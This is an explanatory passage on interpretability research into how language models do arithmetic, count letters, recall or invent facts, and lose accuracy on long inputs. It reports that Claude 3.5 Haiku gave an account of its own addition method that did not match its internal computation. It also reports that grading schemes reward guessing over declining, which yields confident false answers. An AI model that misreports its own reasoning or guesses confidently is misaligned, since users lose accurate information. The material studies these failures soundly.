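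The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding stores the angle's cosine and sine. The attention and MLP layers then combine these values to add the two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output matrix gives each possible answer c the score

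cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

On a clock, where each hour is 30 degrees, 10 is at 300 degrees, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87. The number 3 is at 90 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The angle-addition formulas give the sum of 10 and 3 a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The answer 1 o'clock gets a score of 1, and its neighbors 12 and 2 each get 0.87.

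With 113 numbers, a single frequency can't clearly separate the right answer from every wrong one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, because eight steps make almost exactly one full turn. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answer that is off by 8 totals 1.4.

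When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved the network's performance. They also found that the rotation circuit had grown gradually while the network still used memorized answers for the training pairs. The sudden improvement came when weight decay, which shrinks weights, removed the memorized answers.

Not every network learns this procedure, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). When they fixed the attention weights so that the network couldn't use attention to multiply, it learned an alternative they named Pizza. In this algorithm, the network averages the two numbers' points on the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same total lie on one line through the center, so the MLP layer can identify the total from the line.

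Unlike Clock, Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the center whatever their sum. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In general, Pizza's score for the right answer to a + b shrinks by a factor of |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. For addition modulo 59, a Pizza network reached 32.8% accuracy with one circle and 91.4% with three. Extra circles help because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. A Clock network with three circles got everything right. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm behind such networks, but finding that a network represents numbers on a circle doesn't show which operations it performs on them.

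### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn arithmetic from text that is mostly about other things. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. All three represent a number a mainly with a linear term, which tracks its size, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period of 10 tracks the last digit, and the period of 2 separates odd from even. With the linear term and only one period, the numbers would form a helix.

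To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's vector for it with a helix's approximation of the original number's vector. This raised the original answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original vector itself, 6.13 for the best general-purpose summary with nine dimensions, and 3.09 for a polynomial. But the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

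In GPT-J, attention heads bring both numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the total, and later layers read the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the Clock algorithm, which adds numbers by rotation. The evidence for the helix is stronger than the evidence for the rotation, because the model could represent the total as a helix however it calculated it. GPT-J also gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so any rotation it performs must be imprecise.

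### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and concluded that the models use no general algorithm for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) are enough for any one operation.

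Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". Many of the neurons directly raise the scores of answers that fit their rule. For 226 − 68, 31 answers fit the rule for 150 to 180, and three of those would also fit a rule for results ending in 8. With enough such rules, 158 gets the highest total score.

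Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered from 95% by an average of 29 points. Other rules still supported the right answer. Switching off 25 neurons per layer from several rules that applied to a problem reduced Pythia's accuracy almost to zero. The problems Llama 3 8B got wrong had more applicable rules on average than those it got right, but those rules gave the right answer slightly less total support.

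These rules developed gradually during Pythia's training, with no sign of an exact circuit taking over as one did in the modular network. But Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule themselves, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if its activity overlapped with that rule by more than 60%. The models they studied also treat numbers of up to three digits as single tokens, which makes digit-by-digit methods harder to learn.

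The helix and the rules could describe the same computation. A neuron that responds to even numbers can use the helix's component with period 2, and a neuron that responds to results from 150 to 180 can use the component for size. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features play a part. The remaining disagreement is whether the neurons together carry out one formula that works for every pair of numbers or cover the common cases piece by piece.

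### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Using an attribution graph, Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One approximates the sum, combining "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92". The other looks up the exact last digit, combining a final 6 with a final 9 to get "ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The approximation therefore only has to be right to within about five, and a larger error would make the answer wrong by exactly 10.

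The feature for 6 + 9 resembles an entry in a memorized addition table, but the model also reuses it outside plain sums, much as an algorithm can reuse a step. For example, the feature is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to produce the year 1995, in effect by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998.

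A model's description of its method is poor evidence of the method it used. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph showed no such procedure. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but have to learn to do the calculation without such hints.

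### Carries and off-by-one errors

Long sums depend on carries, and models normally write the leftmost digit first. They must therefore work out each carry before writing the digits to its right. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B, which reads each digit as a separate token, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define a "carry potential" for each position:

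Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. If the sums of the last three columns are 9, 9 and 8, Φ is 0.998 and the carry is 0. If they are 9, 9 and 10, Φ and the carry are both 1.

Qwen3-4B made most of its off-by-one errors where Φ was close to a whole number, and few where it was halfway between two. An exact procedure would handle both cases equally well. This pattern is consistent with the model estimating Φ with a typical error of about 0.05, which would make it get the carry wrong about 16% of the time when Φ is 0.95 and almost never when it is 0.75.

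Wen and colleagues then tried to correct the model's digits by decoding the column sum and the carry from its last layer. This got 86.7% of digits right, barely more than the model's own 86.3%. Supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry is the main weakness. Pushing the internal vector toward a higher or lower carry also changed the digit, and a smaller push was enough when the vector was already near the boundary.

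These errors support the geometric view better than the idea that the model lacks the rules, because the model represents nearly the right quantity but reads it imprecisely. Wen and colleagues suspect that superposition and thinly spread attention cause the imprecision, but they did not test either cause or trace the circuit that computes Φ.

### Why training fails at multiplication

In long multiplication, one digit of the answer can depend on many products. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that aᵢ and bⱼ are digits i and j. Digit k of the answer is then the last digit of

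ĉₖ = (sum of aᵢbⱼ over all i + j = k) + the carry from digit k − 1

To get the thousands digit of 8331 × 5015, you add 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 = 48 and a carry of 1. The total is 49, so the digit is 9 and the next carry is 4. The carry of 1 depends on six other products.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers, written last digit first so that carries would come in their natural order. In one version, the training examples at first included the partial products and running totals. After each pass through the data, they removed eight tokens of this working, until only the question and answer were left.

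| Model and training | Answers fully correct |
|---|---|
| 2 layers, questions and answers only | About 1% |
| 12 layers, questions and answers only | About 1% |
| 2 layers, written steps gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 layers, extra training target for ĉₖ | 99% |

The successful model built a circuit that stores products and retrieves them later. Each head in the first layer attends to one digit from each factor and stores information about the pair at an intermediate position. When the model writes a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the relevant pairs. A first-layer head outputs a weighted average of two digit vectors, not their product, so later layers must still convert the pair into a product. A lookup table would be enough for this conversion, since there are only 100 pairs of digits.

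The model's final layer places the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. This arrangement comes from waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, which are three of the helix's four periods. The model trained only on questions and answers did not have this pattern. It learned the first three digits of the answer and the last one, but never the four in between.

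This is strong evidence that training, rather than the architecture, causes the failure at this length. Two layers are enough to do the task, and adding ten more didn't help. The extra target in the last row of the table trained the second layer's heads to predict ĉₖ at each digit, which provided a useful signal for the middle digits without any worked steps.

The layout of a problem also matters. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication seems to need long-range connections only because models read digits in a single line. When the products are laid out in a grid, each step involves only neighboring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply. Language models do read text in a line, but format matters there too. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small transformer trained on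 a suitable format represented the carry explicitly, along a ring of vectors at the space tokens. The paper suggests that large pretrained models rely on heuristics because their training data never required them to learn a systematic carry.

### Letters inside tokens

In 2024, most language models answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. The usual explanation is tokenization. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a single token for "berry", so the model receives one vector instead of five letters. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) concludes that models can't reason about letters they don't receive. But it also reports that GPT-4o answered correctly when asked to list the letters and then count the r's in the list, so the model could evidently recover the spelling from its tokens.

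To count the r's in a word without writing out steps, a model has to recover each token's spelling, count the r's in each token and add the counts in a single pass. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most errors involved letters that occur more than once in a word, while the frequency of the word or token made no difference. It therefore attributes the errors more to counting than to tokenization. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argues that tokenization can cause miscounts even when the model writes out steps.

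Tokenization and training probably both contribute to miscounts. When a double letter falls inside one token, as in "berry", the model has to get a count of two from a single vector. Training may also bias the model toward low numbers, which are good guesses because most letters appear in a word once or not at all. The problem extended beyond "strawberry". *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) tested GPT-4o on counting the r's in 7,790 words and found a significant failure rate.

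### When counting itself is hard

Counting can be difficult even when every item is a separate token. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) examines how a model could count the copies of one token in a list. Attention takes averages, so without information about position, it produces the same output for a list and for that list written twice.

A model that can work out the length of a list can count each kind of token by giving each kind its own perpendicular direction. For the list "a a b b a c c d a", the average vector is (4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9), and multiplying the first entry by the length, 9, gives four a's. The count is exact if there are at least as many dimensions as kinds of token. With fewer dimensions, the directions overlap, and the other tokens interfere with the count. Yehudai and colleagues proved that once there are twice as many kinds of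 token as dimensions, the error on some lists of length n grows at least as fast as √n.

A head could instead attend only to the matching tokens. If there are c of them, each gets a weight of 1/c, and the MLP layer must turn 1/c back into c. This is easy for small counts, since going from two copies to three lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.33, but going from 100 to 101 lowers it by only 0.0001. The layer can separate all possible counts only if its width grows in proportion to the length of the list.

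These limits don't explain the mistake on "strawberry", because large models have thousands of dimensions and the word has only ten letters, from an alphabet of 26. The theory is more relevant to counting how often a word appears in a long document, where a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens might share 4,000 dimensions. It also concerns exact counts, whereas the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines represents the character count approximately.

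Yehudai and colleagues found that in small transformers with 16 to 64 dimensions, errors grew as the number of distinct tokens rose above the number of dimensions, until the models did no better than guessing the average. More layers and heads only delayed this. They also tested four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, which had to answer immediately. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 got much worse as lists grew longer. Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, which had more training on code, mathematics or synthetic logic problems, made far smaller errors. All four models are transformers of similar size, so the large gap between them is more likely due to training than to architecture. Yehudai and colleagues attribute the remaining decline to the architecture.

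### With written steps and with tools

Models can now multiply fairly large numbers without writing out the steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (July 2026) reported that most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications this way, but even frontier models could not solve five-digit ones. The models it tested include Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the limit may now be higher.

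Written steps help only if each one is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) trained a six-layer model to write out partial products and then add as many as nine of them at once. For 983 × 43, the model correctly wrote 36,000 for 900 × 40, but its final answer was 43,992 instead of 42,269. The model got none of the multi-digit test problems right, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly. The paper attributes the failure to the model's limited depth. But Bai and colleagues' two-layer model combined ten products to compute a single digit, so the cause may instead be the training or the order of the digits.

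Reasoning models are much better at handling letters. OpenAI's o1-preview counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly in 2024, though it took about 22 seconds. Writing out steps did not fix the counting errors of the much smaller Gemma 2, which lost track of its position in long lists, added items that weren't there and sometimes wrote as if it had run code.

A model that can run code avoids these problems, and Yehudai and colleagues recommend using code for exact counting. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be using tools. A correct product from such a model is therefore weak evidence of how its own layers handle numbers, unless the test rules out tools.

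## Why models recall some facts and invent others

A model can work out a sum it has never seen, but no one can deduce a stranger's birthday, so the model must either have stored the date or guess. Researchers call a confident false answer a hallucination. It happens when the model fails both to produce the right answer and to decline to answer. Faulty retrieval or limited storage could explain the first failure, and training that rewards guessing could explain the second.

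### From a name to an attribute

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer. Then they patched in vectors from a run without the noise, one at a time, to see which ones restored the answer.

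Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector in layer 15 of 48, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers act as a memory, with the subject as the key and its properties as the value.

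They tested this by editing the memory. An MLP layer's output matrix W turns the neuron values for a subject, k\*, into a vector Wk\*. To make the same subject produce a new vector v\*, they replaced W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C records which neuron values tend to occur together in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v\*. The outputs for subjects whose keys overlap little with k\* barely change. On a standard test, the edited model gave the inserted answer 99.8% of the time.

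But a successful edit doesn't prove that the model stored the fact in the edited layer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that researchers can also change a fact by editing layers other than those where tracing seems to locate it.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from the subject to the answer in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. For "Beats Music is owned by", which continues with "Apple", the process has three steps:

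1. Early MLP layers add many facts about Beats Music to the residual stream at "Music", the last token of the name.
2. Attention brings the relation, "owned by", to the last position in the sentence.
3. Heads in the upper layers attend from the last position to "Music" and extract "Apple".

In GPT-2 XL, switching off early MLP layers removed about 88% of the subject-related words that the vector at the name would otherwise favor, while switching off attention there removed less than 30%. Before attention layers extracted the right answer, it ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the subject's vector favored. Afterwards, it ranked first in the attention layer's output. This extraction occurred for 68.2% of the questions.

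Some attention heads also store facts. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's weights linked the subject to the answer, so MLP layers can't be the only place facts are stored. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found strong effects from early attention at the last token of the name in GPT-J, probably because those heads join the pieces of the name.

### Why "A is B" need not give "B is A"

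This kind of memory works in one direction. A matrix that maps the key for "Tom Cruise" to a vector favoring his mother's name, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, doesn't necessarily map the key for her name to a vector favoring his.

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed how severe the effect can be. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", phrasing each fact 30 ways but always keeping the name and description in the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest GPT-3 model correctly answered 96.7% of questions in that order and 0.1% of reversed ones. When the name came first, it correctly answered 50.0% and 0.0%, and on the reversed questions it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

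The problem was weaker with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. It had no trouble reversing a fact stated in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data, but they suspected that the data rarely mentioned the parent first.

The usual training method explains the asymmetry. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that predicting the next token of "A is B" trains a model to produce B after A, but never A after B. Other training methods give better results on reversal. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Llama. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and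 colleagues, 2024) reports that training models on text in both directions, while keeping names intact, greatly improved reversal.

These methods may store each fact twice, once in each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained Gemma 3 4B to restore hidden parts of sentences, and it correctly answered 45.0% of reversed questions about invented celebrities. Accuracy fell to zero when training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. The model's vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. Given the difference between two vectors, a linear probe could not tell whether they represented a fact and its reverse or two unrelated facts. The study found little sign of a single representation that works in both directions, though a more complex link could still exist.

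### How many facts fit in a model

A model can't recall a fact it had no room to store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage capacity by training models on invented biographies, whose information content they could calculate exactly. After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. Models without MLP layers stored nearly as much, which fits Geva and colleagues' finding that attention heads also hold facts.

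At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Each of these biographies gives a birth date with 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, which takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits. The birth city (200 options), university (300), field of study (100) and employer (263) take about 31 more bits, and the city of work follows from the employer. At about 47 bits per person, the model could hold the details of roughly 300 million people, ignoring the space needed for their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

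Realistic training data lowers this figure. With 100 exposures per fact instead of 1,000, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When seven eighths of the training text was also junk, the capacity for useful facts fell by another factor of 20, so the same model would hold about 7.5 million biographies. Putting a marker, similar to a website's name, at the start of useful text reduced the loss from junk to a factor of two. A model may therefore lack a fact because its training data mentioned it too rarely, even if the model has plenty of room to store it.

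Estimates of a model's capacity vary with what it has to memorize. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found about 3.6 bits per parameter using random token sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 in a test with random labels. At these rates, a model with 7 billion parameters could store about 25 billion or 5.5 billion bits, although both studies tested far smaller models. Even at the higher rate, the model would leave out many rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

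### Facts that models store but fail to recall

For the largest models, storage no longer seems to be the main problem, at least for facts from Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage before it in the article. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four separate questions about it without that passage, two in the article's order and two reversed.

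GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts a model had not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

The scoring exaggerates the gap between stored and known facts because the standard for knowing is stricter. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, 99% of facts would count as stored and only 66% as known, even with no difference between storage and recall. But on questions in the article's order alone, GPT-5 still failed on about 17% of the facts it had stored, so the scoring doesn't explain the whole gap.

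Results for rare facts also suggest that models have more trouble retrieving facts than storing them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% from the least popular. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages and 63.3% of those from the unpopular ones.

The reversal curse was much milder than in the 2023 experiments. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. On multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and fail only at recall. But multiple choice can't show this, because a model can answer a reversed question using only the original direction. Given "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" and the option "Oasis", a model can recall where Oasis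 first played and check whether it matches the question.

Reasoning gives the clearest evidence that models fail to retrieve facts they have stored. In models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but that the models could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those that were not stored. Each question needs only one fact, so there is little to deduce, and the reasoning probably helps by bringing up related facts that serve as better cues.

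A model sometimes answers a question wrongly even though it can answer the same question, or an equivalent one, correctly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls such a wrong answer a "semantic illusion". Calderon and colleagues found no overall difference between two styles of phrasing, but that comparison would miss errors that occur with one style for some facts and with the other style for other facts.

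### Features that recognize a name

None of this explains why a model answers when it can't find the fact. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, it responded that it had no definite record of such a person. When they instead gave it the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball".

Anthropic traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default in any chat with a user. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened them in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

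In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had earlier used sparse autoencoders to find similar features in Gemma 2. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and the film "12 Angry Men", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names, and one about a famous basketball player. When the researchers changed the weights so that no component could write along that feature's direction, the model declined far less often.

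The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Strengthening it reduced the attention that extraction heads gave to the name, even for people whose details the model could normally recall. The researchers had found both features in the base model, before chat training, so that training seems to have linked refusals to an existing signal of familiarity.

These features are only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues had to add vectors about twice as long as the residual stream, and Anthropic also needed strong interventions. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan.

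### Why a half-familiar name produces a confident error

A model's familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact about that person. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. When asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. The "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for the basketball player Michael Jordan. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to name a paper by Karpathy.

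To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the "can't answer" features start at 5, and the model declines if they stay above 2. Batkin's name doesn't lower them, Karpathy's lowers them by 4 and Jordan's by 5. The model then answers questions about both Karpathy and Jordan, even though this calculation doesn't depend on whether it can recall a paper by Karpathy. Once it starts to answer, a famous deep-learning paper is a plausible guess, given what it knows about Karpathy's field. If this account is right, invented answers should be most common for obscure questions about fairly well-known people.

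Models carry some information about whether a particular answer will be right. In a chat version of Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues found an "unknown" feature that was active before the model answered. When they compared a wrong answer with a right one, the feature had been stronger before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

But such information doesn't always determine whether the model declines. A LessWrong post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether a question has an answer separately from whether it will decline. Anthropic found that asking Claude to play a small child strengthened "I don't know" features, even though Claude could normally answer the question.

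A model also needs memory to recognize which facts it has stored. By a standard result, a memory that recognizes all of its n items and wrongly accepts at most a fraction ε of others needs at least about n log₂(1/ε) bits. For a 1% rate of wrong acceptances, that is about 6.6 bits per item, not much less than the 8.5 bits needed to store a birthday. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a model using its space as efficiently as possible will accept some falsehoods as facts.

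### How training and grading reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training would produce false statements even if every sentence in the data were true. Their proof compares writing statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. It shows that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − (valid answers / invalid answers) − δ

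The misjudgment rate is how often the model's probabilities would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. The last term, δ, measures how poorly those probabilities match the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small because, if δ were large, rescaling the probabilities would reduce the loss.

The proof gives a rough forecast of the error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose 20% of the birthdays mentioned in the training data belong to people whose birthday appears only once. About 20% of further mentions would then concern people whose birthday the model has never seen, according to an estimation method that goes back to Alan Turing. The model can only guess these birthdays from 365 dates, so before any further training it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A larger model would do no better, because the missing birthdays aren't in the data.

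Such errors aren't inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed list of answers could say "I don't know" to every other question. They attribute the errors that remain after further training to how developers grade models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so a guess could only raise the score.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model with a 70% chance of being right would then average 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 points by answering and 0 by declining. Under ordinary grading, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, it would average 0.7 points by answering.

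This proves that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, but it doesn't measure how many invented facts the tests cause. Developers also train models not to guess. Google trained Gemma 2 on examples of declining to answer, and Claude's "can't answer" features are active by default. The Karpathy error occurred despite that default, so an imprecise signal of familiarity can cause errors even in a model trained to decline.

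### Experiments that could separate the causes

Researchers could train a model on invented biographies to control how often it sees each fact and how much it has to store. If storage is the limit, errors on facts from the training data should rise sharply once those facts exceed about 2 bits per parameter. If retrieval is the problem, errors should appear well below that level, and restoring the original wording around a fact should remove many of them. Errors about people who never appeared in the data can't come from either cause, so they would show how readily the model guesses.

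Researchers could test the effect of grading by giving copies of one base model the same further training, varying only the penalty for wrong answers. If rewards for guessing are the main cause of invented answers, a higher penalty should turn wrong answers into "I don't know" without changing the right ones. But if the model can't tell which facts it can recall, it will also start declining questions it used to answer correctly.

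## Why long inputs cause errors

Models also make mistakes about facts stated in the prompt, and long prompts make this worse. Softmax attention may be one cause, because it gives some weight to every token and long texts contain many tokens. Another possible cause is training, which rewards models for using some parts of a text more than others.

The best-known evidence comes from *Lost in the Middle*, in which Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. They varied where that passage appeared. Accuracy was highest when it came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of the questions correctly when given only the passage with the answer, and 56.1% when given no passages. When that passage was in the middle of 20 or 30, the model did worse than with no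 passages.

Some models also struggled to look up an entry in a list of up to 300 pairs of random codes, though Anthropic's Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect. Putting the question both before and after the list almost eliminated these errors. With a causal mask, the vectors for the list can reflect the question only if the question comes first. But the same change made little difference with the Wikipedia passages. These models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

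### How softmax dilutes attention

Suppose one token has an attention score of 10 and every other token has a score of 0. Among n tokens, its weight is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

If the relevant token's attention score is 10 higher than every other token's, it gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much attention as each of them. That is 96% of the attention among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. Its score is the same in all three cases, but at a million tokens the head's output is almost entirely an average of irrelevant values.

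Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this eventually happens to every head that attends to the whole text. A model's vocabulary is finite, its MLP layers are continuous functions, and attention only takes averages, so its internal vectors and attention scores stay bounded however long the text is. As in Hahn's argument about parity, no token in a text of n tokens can then get more than e^δ/n of the weight, where δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. The earlier lookup among a million tokens avoids this limit because its keys grow with the text, whereas a trained model's keys have a fixed size.

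Veličković and colleagues measured δ, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores, in two of Google's Gemma models given about 4,000 tokens of code. It averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion one, but the largest values were 14.8 and 32.7. A head with a δ of 5.7 can give one token among 4,000 at most 7% of its attention, whereas a δ of 14.8 would allow up to 72% even among a million. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out accurate lookup among a million tokens, provided that the heads with the largest δ perform it.

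Veličković and colleagues also trained a single attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its accuracy was 98.6% on 16 items, 53.8% on 1,024 and 12.4% on 16,384, and its attention spread out as the lists grew. They then sharpened the attention without retraining by multiplying the scores by a larger factor when the weights were too even. This raised accuracy on 1,024 items to only 57.7%, which suggests that dilution was just part of the problem. Longer lists also contain more items close to the maximum, and sharper attention can't help if the wrong item has the highest score.

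### Scaling scores with length

A direct remedy for dilution is to multiply every score by s ln n, where s is a learned number. A token that leads the others by g then has a weight of

n^(sg) / (n^(sg) + n − 1)

which stays close to 1 on long texts if sg is greater than 1. In the example above, suppose s is set so that the lead is still 10 at 1,000 tokens. The logarithm of a million is twice that of 1,000, so the lead at a million tokens is 20, and the token gets 99.8% of the attention instead of 2%.

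*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) reports that models with this change could retrieve key information reasonably accurately from texts up to ten times as long as those in training. *TabICLv2* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Chen and colleagues which found that scaling by log n is necessary to keep attention sharp. In *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025), the scaling helped models find a hidden passkey in long texts with almost every positional encoding tested, but the best encoding beat the others with or without it. Dilution is therefore a cause of errors, though fixing it doesn't make up for a poor representation of position.

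### When different inputs produce nearly the same vector

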